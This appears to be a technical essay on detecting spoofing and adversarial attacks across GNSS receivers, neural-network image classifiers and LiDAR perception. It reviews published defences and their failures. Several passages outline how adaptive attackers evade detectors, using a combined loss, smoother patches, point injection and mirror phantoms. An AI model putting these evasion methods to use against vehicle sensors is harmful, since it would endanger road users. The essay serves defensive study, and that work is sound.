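Engineers can train a detector on examples of attacks instead of deriving a rule from physics. In *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection*, Zelinka, Kost and Hrúz (2025) trained neural networks on more than 67,000 simulated sequences of pseudoranges and reached an error rate of 0.16%. However, the same software generated the training and test attacks, and the researchers acknowledge that the method still needs study in the real world. Many detectors for AI inputs have done similarly well against familiar kinds of attack, then failed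 when somebody attacked the detector itself.

Most of these detectors look for adversarial images, and they work much like a power alarm. The designer chooses a score $A(x)$ for how unusual an image $x$ is and finds a threshold $\tau$ that few clean images reach. The system rejects every image with $A(x) \ge \tau$. The score may depend on how confident the classifier is, or on how much the network's internal activity differs from what is usual for that kind of image. It may also come from a second network trained to recognise manipulated images.

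Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors on small images of handwritten digits and of objects such as trucks and aeroplanes. An ordinary attack searches for an image $x'$ that looks like the original $x$ but that the classifier assigns to a class of the attacker's choosing. Carlini and Wagner acted as adaptive attackers, who know the detector and design the attack to pass it. For one detector, they minimised

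$$\lVert x' - x \rVert^2 + c\,\bigl(\ell(x') + \ell_D(x')\bigr)$$

where $\ell$ falls as the classifier moves towards the wrong class, $\ell_D$ falls as the detector's score becomes more normal, and $c$ sets how much these goals count against keeping the change small. They attacked the others in a similar way, and all ten failed.

One detector caught 98.5% of attacks by people who didn't know about it, but the adaptive attack succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger on average. Another detector looked for outliers by comparing the network's internal activity on an image with its activity on training images. By this measure, 80% of the manipulated object images looked more typical than the originals, even though the attack had not been designed to evade this detector, so a search for outliers would not single them out.

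The most resistant detector ran the network many times with random parts switched off and checked whether its answers agreed. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, with 60% of the images still detected. After they changed the function they were minimising, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. The object images had to be altered five times more than usual, but people still could not see the alterations. The first result alone would have made the detector look fairly strong, so a failed attack is only weak evidence that a defence works.

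### Why rejecting is nearly as hard as classifying

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that there is a limit to how much easier it can be to reject a suspicious image than to classify it correctly.

Take a detector that either labels an image or rejects it. It is robust on an image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance $\epsilon$. Tramèr uses such a detector to build a classifier that always gives an answer and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$. Given an image $\hat{x}$ that an attacker has moved by at most $\epsilon/2$, the classifier works like this:

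1. It runs the detector on $\hat{x}$ and uses the label if there is one.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches the images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and uses the label of that image.

The search always succeeds, because the original $x$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other image $x'$ first, but the triangle inequality limits how far that image can be from the original:

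$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$$

Within this distance the detector never accepts an image with a wrong label, so the classifier's answer is correct. Tramèr also proved a converse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector robust at $\epsilon$. Apart from computing time, the option to reject inputs therefore at most doubles the distance at which robustness is possible.

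Computing time is a large exception. Searching all the nearby images would take far too long for anyone to build a working classifier from the construction. The theorem does not show that robust detection is impossible, and it leaves open whether an efficient detector could exist where no efficient classifier does. Tramèr doubts that one could, though this is a judgement about current techniques and not part of the proof. Data seem to limit today's robust classifiers more than computing power does, and the construction needs no extra data.

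He used the theorem to test whether the results claimed for 14 published detectors were plausible. For 12 of them, the results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One detector's results implied 75% accuracy under attack at a distance where the best classifier achieved 30%. Most of the 14 had never been tested against an adaptive attacker, which is the most likely explanation for these results.

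The theorem has two further limits that matter for sensors in the street. Its proof requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, but adversarial patches are usually measured by the number of adjoining pixels they cover, which does not obey it. The theorem also concerns a detector whose only input is the image. A map or a second sensor gives a defender information that the attacker may not control.

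### Recent tests against attackers who know the detector

The 2017 experiments are old and used tiny images, but newer tests of standard detectors gave similar results. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested four of these detectors, each against an attack designed for it. Between 97% and 100% of the successful adversarial images got past the detectors.

They also built a detector. It starts as a copy of the classifier, and they trained it on images designed to fool both the classifier and the copy. The system rejects an image when the copy gives little support to the classifier's answer. This reduced the share of successful attacks to between 51% and 57%. The improvement came mainly from training on these adaptive attacks, since a version trained without them let through 99.8%.

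This is real progress, but the tests limited the change in each pixel value to about 3% of its range. When the limit applied to the total change in the image instead, about 95% of attacks evaded the detector on two of the three image sets, and 38% did on the third. The detector also rejects about 5% of clean images, so a camera taking 30 images a second would produce about 90 false alarms a minute, whereas the Stanford team aimed for one in 12 days. When the threshold is set to reject 1% of clean images, the detector catches only 22% to 29% of attacks under the limit it was trained for.

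Other defences have similar problems. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a decade in which adaptive attacks repeatedly broke the defences researchers proposed. Training the classifier itself on adversarial images has withstood adaptive attacks, but it makes the classifier less accurate on clean images and does not protect against other kinds of attack.

All of these attacks change pixels in a stored image, which an attacker who can only alter the environment cannot do. Printed patches are more realistic. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 defences against 94 types of patch, most designed to hide a person from an object detector. They scored each detector by its average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. The patches reduced the average score for finding people to 31, and nine of the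 defences raised it to between 56 and 77.

Adaptive attacks again got past many of the defences. One defence detects patches by looking for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, so it fails when the attacker makes the patch smoother. A defence called PAD resisted the attacks well, apparently because its model is so complicated that attackers struggle to compute which changes would help. That difficulty is a poor guarantee of security. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, seven of nine defences at a 2018 conference seemed strong for the same reason, and researchers found ways around all seven. PAD also needs about 30 seconds per image, which is far too long for a car.

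Two defences look for properties that a patch seems to need. One searches for areas of high entropy, where pixel values are unusually disordered, and the other for unusually strong activity inside the network. An attacker can suppress either sign, but the patch then works less well. This trade-off is the closest parallel to a spoofer having to overpower the true signal. Both defences were weak to begin with, averaging scores of 59 and 57.

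An attacker who makes a patch resemble an ordinary picture gives up some of its effect, as a spoofer does by keeping the power low. Most defences did little against these patches, but the patches also did less damage. Without any defence, the detectors still scored 71 to 73 against them, compared with 34 to 44 against three more conspicuous types.

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 types of patch and photographed them at several distances, angles and light levels. Most defences that had worked on digital images also worked on these photographs. PAD was an exception because it often mistook people for patches. But they tested the printed patches separately from the adaptive attacks. The defence that fails against smoother patches did well against the printed ones, so the physical results may overstate its robustness.

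### Which attacks leave an energy trace

Power monitoring works because a spoofer usually has to overpower a true signal that carries the same code. A neural network is easier to attack because many small changes to its input can add up. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, $\sum_i w_i x_i$. If the attacker changes every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction helps the attack, the score shifts by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, which grows in proportion to $n$. Random changes of the same size shift it only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. Correlation in a receiver pulls a satellite signal out of the noise in the same way.

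A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with weights of similar size the chosen pattern has about 55 times the effect of a random one with the same energy. The advantage grows with image size. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but for small changes they often behave much like one. A pattern too faint to alter the image's overall brightness can therefore change the network's answer, and no measurement of total energy would reveal it.

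An environment attacker can rarely deliver such a pattern. It would have to survive printing, changes of light and angle, and the camera's own noise. Physical attacks therefore tend to be much stronger than digital ones, which gives the defender more to look for. How much of this shows up as energy depends on the attack:

- **Dazzling a camera** drives pixels to their maximum value, so a simple count of saturated pixels would notice it. As with the receivers in Norway, noticing is easier than naming, because low sun and headlights have the same effect.
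- **Injecting laser pulses into a LiDAR** adds light that the sensor can measure. Echoes weaken with distance, so a pulse that is too strong for its apparent distance is suspicious, much like a C/N0 that is too high for the power received. The comparison is looser, though, because a reflective road sign returns far more light than dark clothing at the same distance. An attacker who adjusts the strength of the pulses has plenty of room.
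- **A conspicuous patch** adds no energy of its own. It only reflects the light that falls on it, so what gives it away is its unusual pattern. The defender has to learn from examples which patterns are unusual, and the tests of patch defences show how unreliable that is.
- **A mirror in front of a LiDAR or a few plain stickers on a sign** may leave neither extra energy nor an unusual pattern. To catch them, a defender needs a second source of information about the same place.

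## Telling an attack from natural distortion

A false signal too weak to trigger a power check still overlaps with the true one and distorts the correlation peak the receiver uses to measure the delay. But a reflection from a building distorts the peak in much the same way.

### The shape of a clean peak

Engineers call the plus and minus values of a satellite's code chips. In the civil GPS code a chip lasts about a microsecond, in which the signal travels about 300 metres. Suppose the receiver's copy of the code is off by a fraction $t$ of a chip. For a share $1-|t|$ of each chip, the copy still overlaps the matching chip in the signal, and the products are all positive. For the rest it overlaps a neighbouring chip, which has the same sign only about half the time, so those products cancel out. Scaled so that its peak is 1, the correlation is therefore

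$$R(t) = 1 - |t| \quad \text{for } |t| \le 1, \qquad R(t) = 0 \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

The graph is a symmetric triangle because an early copy has the same effect as an equally late one. In practice, the receiver's filters round off the tip.

The receiver samples this triangle at three points: early ($E$), prompt ($P$) and late ($L$), here at −0.5, 0 and +0.5 chips. If $E$ and $L$ differ, it shifts its copy until they match, which is how it follows a signal. The same samples give a simple measure of skew:

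$$\frac{E - L}{2P}$$

Dividing by $P$ removes the effect of the signal's strength. Chiarello's 2021 doctoral thesis from Padua, *Signal Processing Techniques for the Protection of GNSS Signals and URLLC Networks*, leaves out the factor of 2, which changes only the scale.

If a second signal of equal strength arrives half a chip late, its triangle is centred on +0.5, so it adds nothing to the early sample, 0.5 to the prompt sample and 1 to the late sample. The table shows this case and three others, assuming that the sampling points stay centred on the true peak and that the two signals' carrier waves are in step.

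| What the receiver hears | $E$ | $P$ | $L$ | $(E-L)/2P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true signal alone | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| With an equal copy, 0.5 chips late | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1/3 |
| With a half-strength reflection, 0.5 chips late | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 | −0.2 |
| With an equal copy, 2 chips late | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

A working receiver moves its sampling points to stay centred on the signal. The sum of two equal triangles half a chip apart is symmetric about their midpoint, so once the receiver centres its sampling points there, $E$ and $L$ are equal and the early-minus-late measure returns to zero. The peak is still too flat, with $(E+L)/P$ at 1.33, compared with 1 for a clean signal. This may help explain why the early-minus-late measure did worst of the four that Chiarello tested. The other three, which compare the height of one or both sides with the height of the peak, did about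 equally well.

Even the three better measures needed a strong signal. In Chiarello's first simulations, none of the measures worked at a C/N0 of 25 dB-Hz, and performance became acceptable only at 55 dB-Hz, which is unrealistically high for a receiver on the ground. In a separate test with a software receiver, the same three did well at 45 dB-Hz for some delays, with the threshold set for one false alarm in a hundred readings. That receiver took a thousand readings a second, so this threshold would produce about ten false alarms a second unless the receiver averaged its readings.

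### Reflections, and a short time to look

Multipath means extra copies of a signal that arrive after reflecting off buildings, water or ground. In the table, a reflection differs from an attack only in the size of the skew, which does not reliably distinguish them. If the reflection's carrier wave arrives exactly out of step, the reflection subtracts from the true signal instead of adding to it. The half-strength reflection then gives samples of 0.5, 0.75 and 0. Its skew is +1/3, as large as the equal-strength attack's.

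Engineers used these measures to monitor multipath long before anyone applied them to spoofing, so the resemblance is unsurprising. Psiaki and Humphreys therefore want a detector to rule out multipath before it raises an alarm. Chiarello's simulations included no multipath, so their false-alarm rates come only from noise and don't indicate how often false alarms would occur on a street with tall buildings.

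Arrival time helps a little in telling a false signal from a reflection. A reflection travels farther than the direct signal, so it always arrives later, whereas a false signal may arrive first. But a building can weaken the direct signal until the reflection is stronger, and the receiver then picks up a weak signal followed by a strong one, as it might in an attack.

The distortion also disappears once the false peak is far enough from the true one, which with samples half a chip to either side means more than 1.5 chips, or about 450 metres. The time this takes depends on how fast the attacker moves the false position. At half a metre per second, the speed in the yacht experiment, no pseudorange can change by 450 metres in less than 15 minutes. Psiaki and Humphreys therefore recommend monitoring drift at the same time, because an attacker who must move the false position slowly to avoid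 detection leaves the distortion visible for longer.

They also describe a search that works after the peaks have separated. The receiver keeps scanning the whole range of possible delays for a second signal with a code it is already tracking. This takes so much computing that they suggest checking one satellite at a time.

An attacker can try to erase the evidence by transmitting the exact negative of each true signal along with the false one. The negative cancels the true signal only if the attacker matches the true signal's strength and the phase of its carrier wave at the target's antenna. Chiarello's simulated attacker did not know the phase, and the attack with cancellation worked no better than a plain one.

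Few users could run even the simplest form of such a check today. It needs the correlation samples themselves, and Argo and colleagues report that smartphones do not make them available to apps.

### Why power and distortion belong together

A much stronger false signal hides the distortion. Suppose it has ten times the true signal's amplitude, and the receiver has centred its samples on the false peak. The true signal is now a faint copy half a chip early. It raises the early sample from 0.5 to 0.6 and the prompt sample from 1 to 1.05, for a skew of only 0.05. But ten times the amplitude is a hundred times the power. Ten such signals would raise the total power by about 12 dB, compared with 0.6 dB for the ten of typical strength, and would almost certainly trigger a power alarm set at 1 or 2 dB.

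If the false signal has twice the true amplitude, the skew is 0.2 and the power rises by about 2 dB, so both checks can detect it. The power reading also helps identify the cause, because half-strength reflections of ten satellite signals add less than 0.2 dB. A distorted peak together with a clear rise in power therefore suggests a transmitter. A false signal about as strong as the true one is harder to identify, because the rise in power is too small to stand out and a reflection could have caused the distortion.

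Psiaki and Humphreys ranked 13 attacks and the defences against them. They gave distortion monitoring alone an intermediate chance of detecting most of the attacks. When it was combined with monitoring of power, sudden jumps and drift, they gave it a high chance of detecting nine, including the five cheapest. The other four all involve cancelling the true signals. The ratings are Psiaki and Humphreys's judgement, but the arithmetic supports them.

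### Objects that fail to block the light

Forged objects in LiDAR data tend to be detectable because they do not block light. A real car stops the pulses that hit it, so the sensor records a dense surface with an empty region behind it. A car a few metres ahead normally returns about 2,000 points, but attackers in 2020 research could inject at most 200. The other pulses passed through the space where the forged car appeared and came back from the road beyond.

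Sun, Cao and colleagues showed in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* why object detectors accept a fake car made of so few points. Detectors learn to recognise cars that return few points because they are far away or half hidden behind another car, but they do not learn that a car a few metres ahead with nothing in between should return many more. By injecting only 60 points, the researchers fooled all three types of detector about 80% of the time.

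Their defence, CARLO, checks every car that the detector reports. It takes the cone of directions from the sensor to the box that the detector has drawn around the car, and computes

$$g = \frac{\text{points behind the box}}{\text{all points in the cone}}$$

A real car lets few pulses past, so $g$ is small. Points from the ground make this test less reliable, so CARLO uses it only to settle the clear cases. For the rest, it divides the box into cells 25 centimetres wide and calculates the share that must contain only air because a pulse crossed them to reach a measured point. This share is low for a real car, where most cells lie behind the visible surface and no pulse reaches them, and high for a forged car, which is mostly air. This second test takes about 100 milliseconds per car, too slow to run on every car, but the two-stage check averages 8.5 milliseconds.

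On recorded drives with forged cars added to the data, CARLO cut the attack's average success rate to 5.5%. It caught about 95% of the forgeries, and at least 99.5% of the objects it flagged were forged. The real cars it flagged by mistake were all at least 40 metres away.

These results make CARLO look better than it is, for two reasons. The researchers put forged cars into every scene, but forgeries are rare on ordinary roads, so a much larger share of the alarms there would be false. They also tried an adaptive attack meant to shrink the detector's box so that less of it was air. The attack failed, but the researchers explain that it could hardly change the size of the box, so it was a weak test.

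CARLO works poorly on pedestrians and cyclists, who return few points even when they are real. Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020), in *Shadow-Catcher*, therefore looked at the empty region behind an object. In 120 recorded scenes they found such a shadow behind 597 of 607 objects. Its length follows from similar triangles. If the sensor is at height $H$ and the far side of an object of height $h$ is at distance $d$, the shadow extends

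$$l = \frac{d\,h}{H - h}$$

beyond the object. A metre-high object eight metres from a sensor mounted at two metres casts an eight-metre shadow.

Shadow-Catcher counts the points in the lowest 20 centimetres of this region. It gives more weight to points near the object or the centre line, because stray points are common along the edges. It detected 94% of forged cars, pedestrians and cyclists placed five to eight metres ahead, and wrongly flagged 6.9% of real objects. At that rate, if the errors were independent, about one in four scans with four real objects in view would contain a false alarm.

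Attackers could exploit the shadow check itself by injecting points behind a real pedestrian to make the pedestrian look forged. Shadow-Catcher therefore has a second stage, which examines how points are clustered within a suspicious shadow. Fooling this stage took at least 200 injected points, the most that any known attacker could manage at the time.

Both defences depend on that limit. Between five and ten metres away, a patch of road two metres square returned 859 points on average, far more than an attacker could suppress. Beyond ten metres the two numbers were comparable, so Hau and colleagues limited their check to ten metres. They conceded that no defence would be viable against an attacker who could match the sensor's point density.

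### What later tests did to these defences

Other researchers soon reproduced both checks and got weaker results. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) found that CARLO protected only against forged cars close in front of the vehicle. Shadow-Catcher had trouble even with simple attacks because its shadow estimates were noisy.

Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *ADoPT*, tested CARLO on a different set of recordings, made with a 32-beam LiDAR instead of a 64-beam one. CARLO flagged 47% to 48% of scans without an attack and only 48% to 54% of scans with one, which is close to chance. These figures count whole scans, whereas the original study counted objects. The team was also promoting a rival method, which compares successive scans, but two of its members had helped design CARLO and so had little reason to make it look bad. They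 blame the poor results on CARLO's reliance on the detector's boxes, which often fit objects loosely.

Attackers can also remove real objects from the data instead of adding false ones. *You Can't See Me* (2022) reports that CARLO gives no protection against such an attack. CARLO can also do harm, because a real pedestrian with most points missing looks like a sparse forgery, and CARLO may discard the few points that are left.

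Designers built each check around the attack they had in mind, and *Exorcising ''Wraith''* (2023) notes that nobody had systematically tested the earlier defences against other attacks. Most of them also protect only object detection and, according to *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), do nothing for a vehicle that finds its own position by matching laser scans. Inspecting the raw waveform of the returning light reveals false pulses, but commercial LiDARs rarely make the waveform available, much as smartphones do not expose their correlation samples.

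### Mirrors, glass and wet roads

A mirror costing tens of dollars gives an attacker the full density of points that Hau and colleagues feared. It is also the closest LiDAR counterpart to multipath, because in both cases the sensor mistakes a longer, reflected path for a direct one. The sensor's own pulses trace out the reflected object completely, including its empty far side, so the phantom satisfies the rules that CARLO and Shadow-Catcher test.

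Even so, *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that looks for traces of the mirror instead of flaws in the phantom. The software first finds large flat surfaces that might be mirrors. Every line of sight to a phantom must pass through the mirror's outline, and because a mirror is opaque, nothing that appears behind it can be a direct measurement. The light also bounces off the mirror twice, so a mirror that reflects a share $\rho$ of the light leaves the phantom with $\rho^2$ of the brightness it would otherwise have, or 64% at 80% reflectance.

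On nine recordings of a real mirror attack, MirrorGuard removed 96.3% of the phantom's points and kept 99.99% of the other points. Of the points it removed, 98.3% belonged to the phantom. In a driving simulator, a car without the defence stopped for the phantom and the car behind hit it. With the defence, neither happened. The researchers considered only flat, fixed mirrors that are large and bright enough to find. They did not cover attacks that hide objects, or the effects of weather and lighting.

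None of the three traces would be enough alone. Testing only for darkness, for instance, also flags dark asphalt and ordinary shadows. Harmless surfaces cause most of the other anomalies too. *Seeing is Deceiving* explains that windows, wet roads and glossy cars reflect laser light like mirrors, which can create phantom points or make real ones vanish. A wet road that reflects the pulses away leaves an empty patch that resembles a shadow. Shadow-Catcher missed some forgeries because they stood where the LiDAR had recorded no ground, and a wet road would add more such places. Most of Shadow-Catcher's false alarms occurred when a larger object stood behind a smaller one and filled the smaller one's shadow with points.

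Rain and exhaust fumes can look like a forgery as well. Drops and vapour reflect some pulses and let others through, a pattern CARLO treats as a fake car. The published figures for CARLO and Shadow-Catcher do not show how often this would cause false alarms.

Sometimes a car should respond the same way whether a false reading is natural or the result of an attack. For example, it should treat a phantom car reflected in a shop window the same way as one created by an attacker's mirror. The detectors that CARLO protected occasionally mistook a flower bed for a car, and CARLO removed some of these errors along with the forgeries, which slightly improved the detectors' accuracy. The cause matters when the response is drastic, such as an emergency stop or a decision to distrust the LiDAR altogether, because a car that responded this way to every wet road would be useless.

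### Real objects leave real traces

Such checks cannot detect most misleading scenes, because the objects in them are real. For example, a stop sign with stickers blocks the laser and casts a shadow like any other sign.

Hau and Demetriou (2022) provide a partial exception in *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, which reversed the test by looking for shadows without a reported object. An attacker may shape or place a real obstacle so that the detector overlooks it, but the obstacle still blocks the light, and the resulting empty region shows where it stands. *You Can't See Me* reproduced a defence of this kind and matched 92.9% of ordinary objects to their shadows. This defence detects that something is in the road and how far away it is, which is enough for the car to brake. It does not help when the model finds an object but misclassifies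 it, since a stop sign casts the same shadow however the model classifies it.

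## Agreement among redundant measurements

Under an open sky, a receiver usually picks up signals from more than the four satellites it needs, and receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) uses the extra pseudoranges to test whether all the pseudoranges agree. RAIM needs no extra hardware, and engineers have recently applied it to the output of a neural network. It works well when a single measurement is wrong, but it does not detect attacks whose false measurements agree with one another.

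### How the test works

Close to a rough guess of the position, pseudoranges change almost in proportion to the unknowns. The receiver can therefore treat them as a linear system, which Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, write as

$$\mathbf{z} = H\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{v} + \mathbf{f}$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ holds the $m$ measurements and $\mathbf{x}$ the $n$ unknowns, both counted from the rough guess. Each entry of the matrix $H$ is the amount by which one measurement changes when one unknown changes by one unit. The vector $\mathbf{v}$ is ordinary noise, and $\mathbf{f}$ is any fault, which is zero when all is well. The receiver computes the least-squares estimate, which makes the squared residuals as small as possible in total, and then the residuals themselves:

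$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = (H^\top H)^{-1}H^\top \mathbf{z}, \qquad \mathbf{r} = \mathbf{z} - H\hat{\mathbf{x}}$$

If the noise in every measurement has standard deviation $\sigma$, the test statistic is the sum of the squared residuals divided by the noise variance, $\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert^2/\sigma^2$. Without a fault, it follows a chi-square distribution with $m-n$ degrees of freedom, the distribution of the sum of $m-n$ independent squared standard normal variables. The designer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate and looks up the corresponding threshold. For one false alarm in a million tests, the threshold is about 24 with one spare measurement and 28 with two.

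For satellite navigation $n$ is four, so a fifth satellite provides the first spare measurement. A fault in one of the five generally leaves a residual, but the receiver cannot identify the faulty satellite, because whichever one it drops, the other four will fit perfectly. With six satellites, the receiver can drop each in turn and test whether the remaining five agree. Normally only the group without the faulty satellite does, although some satellite arrangements can make another group agree too.

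*Position-based Rogue Access Point Detection* (2024) distinguishes two forms of receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). Residual-based RAIM tests the residuals statistically. Solution separation assumes that certain satellites are faulty and computes positions from the others to find which groups contain the fault. Engineers have built both methods into working systems.

### Three beacons on a line

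A smaller example shows what the test can and cannot detect. Suppose a receiver is somewhere on a straight road, at an unknown position $x$, and its clock error adds an unknown distance $b$ to every reading. Three beacons stand at 0, 1,000 and −500 metres. If the receiver is between the first two, the readings are

$$x + b, \qquad 1000 - x + b, \qquad x + 500 + b$$

There are three measurements and two unknowns, so one measurement is spare. The receiver's true position is $x = 400$, with $b = 0$. All distances are in metres. The noise has a standard deviation of 5 metres, but the table leaves the noise out to keep the numbers simple.

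| What happens | Readings | Estimated $x$ | Estimated $b$ | Residuals | Statistic | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 400, 600, 900 | 400 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First reading 60 too long | 460, 600, 900 | 415 | 15 | 30, 0, −30 | 72 | 15 |
| Third reading 60 too short | 400, 600, 840 | 385 | −15 | 30, 0, −30 | 72 | 15 |
| Second reading 60 too long | 400, 660, 900 | 370 | 30 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 30 |
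| All three readings fit $x = 460$ | 460, 540, 960 | 460 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 60 |

When the first reading is 60 metres too long, the statistic is $(30^2 + 30^2)/5^2 = 72$, three times the threshold, and the alarm goes off. The receiver still cannot identify which beacon's reading is wrong, because a third reading that is 60 metres too short would leave the same residuals.

An error in the second reading goes unnoticed. The first and third beacons are on the same side of the receiver, so both measure $x + b$ and their readings can be checked against each other. Only the second beacon separates the position from the clock error, so its reading can't be checked against the other two. A spare measurement helps detect an error only if the faulty reading can be predicted from the others.

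In the last row, an attacker has computed all three readings from one false position, so they agree. As a result, the test raises an alarm for a position error of 15 metres but not for one of 60 metres.

### Errors that leave no residual

The second and last kinds of error in the example have the same mathematical form. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, described it for control centres that estimate the state of a grid from meter readings. Suppose an attacker adds $H\mathbf{c}$ to the measurements, where $\mathbf{c}$ is any change to the unknowns. The least-squares estimate moves from $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ to $\hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{c}$, and the new residual is

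$$(\mathbf{z} + H\mathbf{c}) - H(\hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{c}) = \mathbf{z} - H\hat{\mathbf{x}}$$

This is the old residual, so any test based on residuals gives the same result as before, however large $\mathbf{c}$ is. In the beacon example, shifting the position by 60 metres means adding $(60, -60, 60)$ to the measurements, which is $H\mathbf{c}$ for $\mathbf{c} = (60, 0)$. Lowering the threshold or combining the residuals differently would not help.

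Liu and colleagues showed that grid engineers' existing methods for finding several related bad readings fail to catch attackers, because they all assume that bad readings leave large residuals. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker usually needed to control only 10 meters to put a chosen error into one unknown. So few were enough because most entries of a grid's $H$ are zero, so changing one unknown affects few readings.

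A pseudorange depends on all three coordinates and the clock, so a GNSS spoofer has to fake more of the measurements. Liu and colleagues also proved that controlling any $m - n + 1$ measurements is enough for an invisible attack. With ten satellites ($m = 10$) and four unknowns ($n = 4$), that is seven measurements, and the spoofer needs all seven if the satellites are well spread across the sky.

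In other respects the spoofer's task is easier. A grid attacker needs to know $H$, which power companies keep secret, and needs access to the meters. The satellites broadcast their own orbits, so anyone can compute $H$ for a receiver at a known place. A spoofer doesn't even need $H$, since any good signal simulator produces a consistent set of false signals, as Psiaki and Humphreys point out. RAIM does catch a crude spoofer who sends one or more false signals without making them agree.

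### How many false sensors a system can tolerate

If an attacker controls only some of the sensors, a defender might hope to find the true state despite the false readings. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out when this is possible. They call $q$ errors correctable if some procedure recovers the true state whichever $q$ sensors the attacker corrupts and whatever false values those sensors report. For readings taken at a single moment, the condition is that every change of state alters more than $2q$ of them:

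$$|\operatorname{supp}(H\mathbf{c})| > 2q \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{c} \neq 0$$

where $\operatorname{supp}(H\mathbf{c})$ is the set of readings that the change $\mathbf{c}$ affects.

To see why, suppose a change in the state affected only $2q$ readings. The attacker could falsify $q$ of them to match the changed state and leave the other $q$ alone. Then $q$ readings would support the true state, $q$ would support the false one, and the rest would fit both. The same thing happens when the first and third beacons disagree.

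The numbers of satellites given earlier follow from this condition. If the satellites are well spread, a change in position and clock can leave at most three pseudoranges unchanged, because four would determine all the unknowns. With $p$ satellites, every change therefore alters at least $p - 3$ pseudoranges, and correcting $q$ errors requires $p - 3 > 2q$. Correcting for one false satellite requires six satellites in total, two require eight, and three require ten. Detecting $q$ errors without correcting them requires only $p - 3 > q$, so five satellites are enough to detect a single false one.

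A receiver tracking ten satellites cannot tolerate four false signals, even though the other six are true, because the attacker can choose a false state that also fits three of the true signals. Seven signals then agree with the false state and six with the true one.

If the system's motion follows known equations, readings from several moments can help correct errors from more sensors. Fawzi and colleagues proved that for almost all such systems, the number of false sensors that can be corrected rises to the largest whole number below half the total, and can never exceed it. The best procedure finds the state that implies the fewest false sensors. That search is impractical for large systems, so they propose minimising the total size of the discrepancies instead. A computer can do this quickly, but the method may tolerate fewer false sensors.

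These results hold for false values of any size, as long as the number of corrupted sensors is limited. They also assume that the set of corrupted sensors stays the same and that the uncorrupted sensors report without noise. Fawzi and colleagues justify the fixed set by the time an attacker needs to gain control of each sensor. That is reasonable for an industrial plant, where an intruder might have to break into devices one at a time.

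Comparing redundant measurements can expose false ones only if enough of them are true, and GNSS spoofing can violate that condition. One transmitter can send false versions of every satellite's signal to the same antenna, and once it works for four satellites, adding six more takes little extra effort. If every measurement is false, having more satellites doesn't help. Partial success can be just as bad. If the spoofer captures seven satellites out of ten, a receiver that rejects as few measurements as possible will discard the three true ones.

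The bound is still useful if $q$ counts only the channels that an attacker has to capture separately. All the satellite signals that one antenna receives in one frequency band then count as little more than a single sensor.

### Runway corners found by a neural network

RAIM needs an equation that links the measurements to the unknowns, and most of what a camera sees has no such equation. A runway is an exception, because its shape and position are known precisely. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, used this to check a neural network that could help an aircraft land by camera. Their software works as follows:

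1. The network estimates where the four corners of the runway are in the image, and gives a standard deviation for each coordinate.
2. The software searches for the aircraft position and orientation from which the real corners would appear closest to the estimated ones. It gives less weight to coordinates with a large standard deviation.
3. It computes where the corners should appear from that position and orientation, and takes the differences from the network's estimates as the residuals.
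4. It divides the residuals by the standard deviations, adds up their squares and compares the result with a chi-square threshold.

Each of the four corners gives a horizontal and a vertical measurement, eight in all. The aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, which leaves two spare measurements.

The team trained its networks on about 10,000 images of runway approaches and tested them on another 1,261. The networks' average errors ranged from 0.5 to 0.8 pixels. On images without deliberate faults, the statistic closely followed the chi-square distribution. This is encouraging because a neural network's errors are not guaranteed to behave like the noise in a radio receiver.

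A typical mistake of the network is to place the far end of the runway much too close, in one example by 184 metres. No aircraft position makes a runway of the known length look like that, so the residuals are large. To imitate this mistake on all the test images, the researchers kept the network's estimates and moved the reference points for the far end 184 metres beyond their true location. The resulting statistics were clearly separate from the normal ones. The test covered only one kind of mistake of one size, simulated after the network had run, and did not include any attempt to deceive the system.

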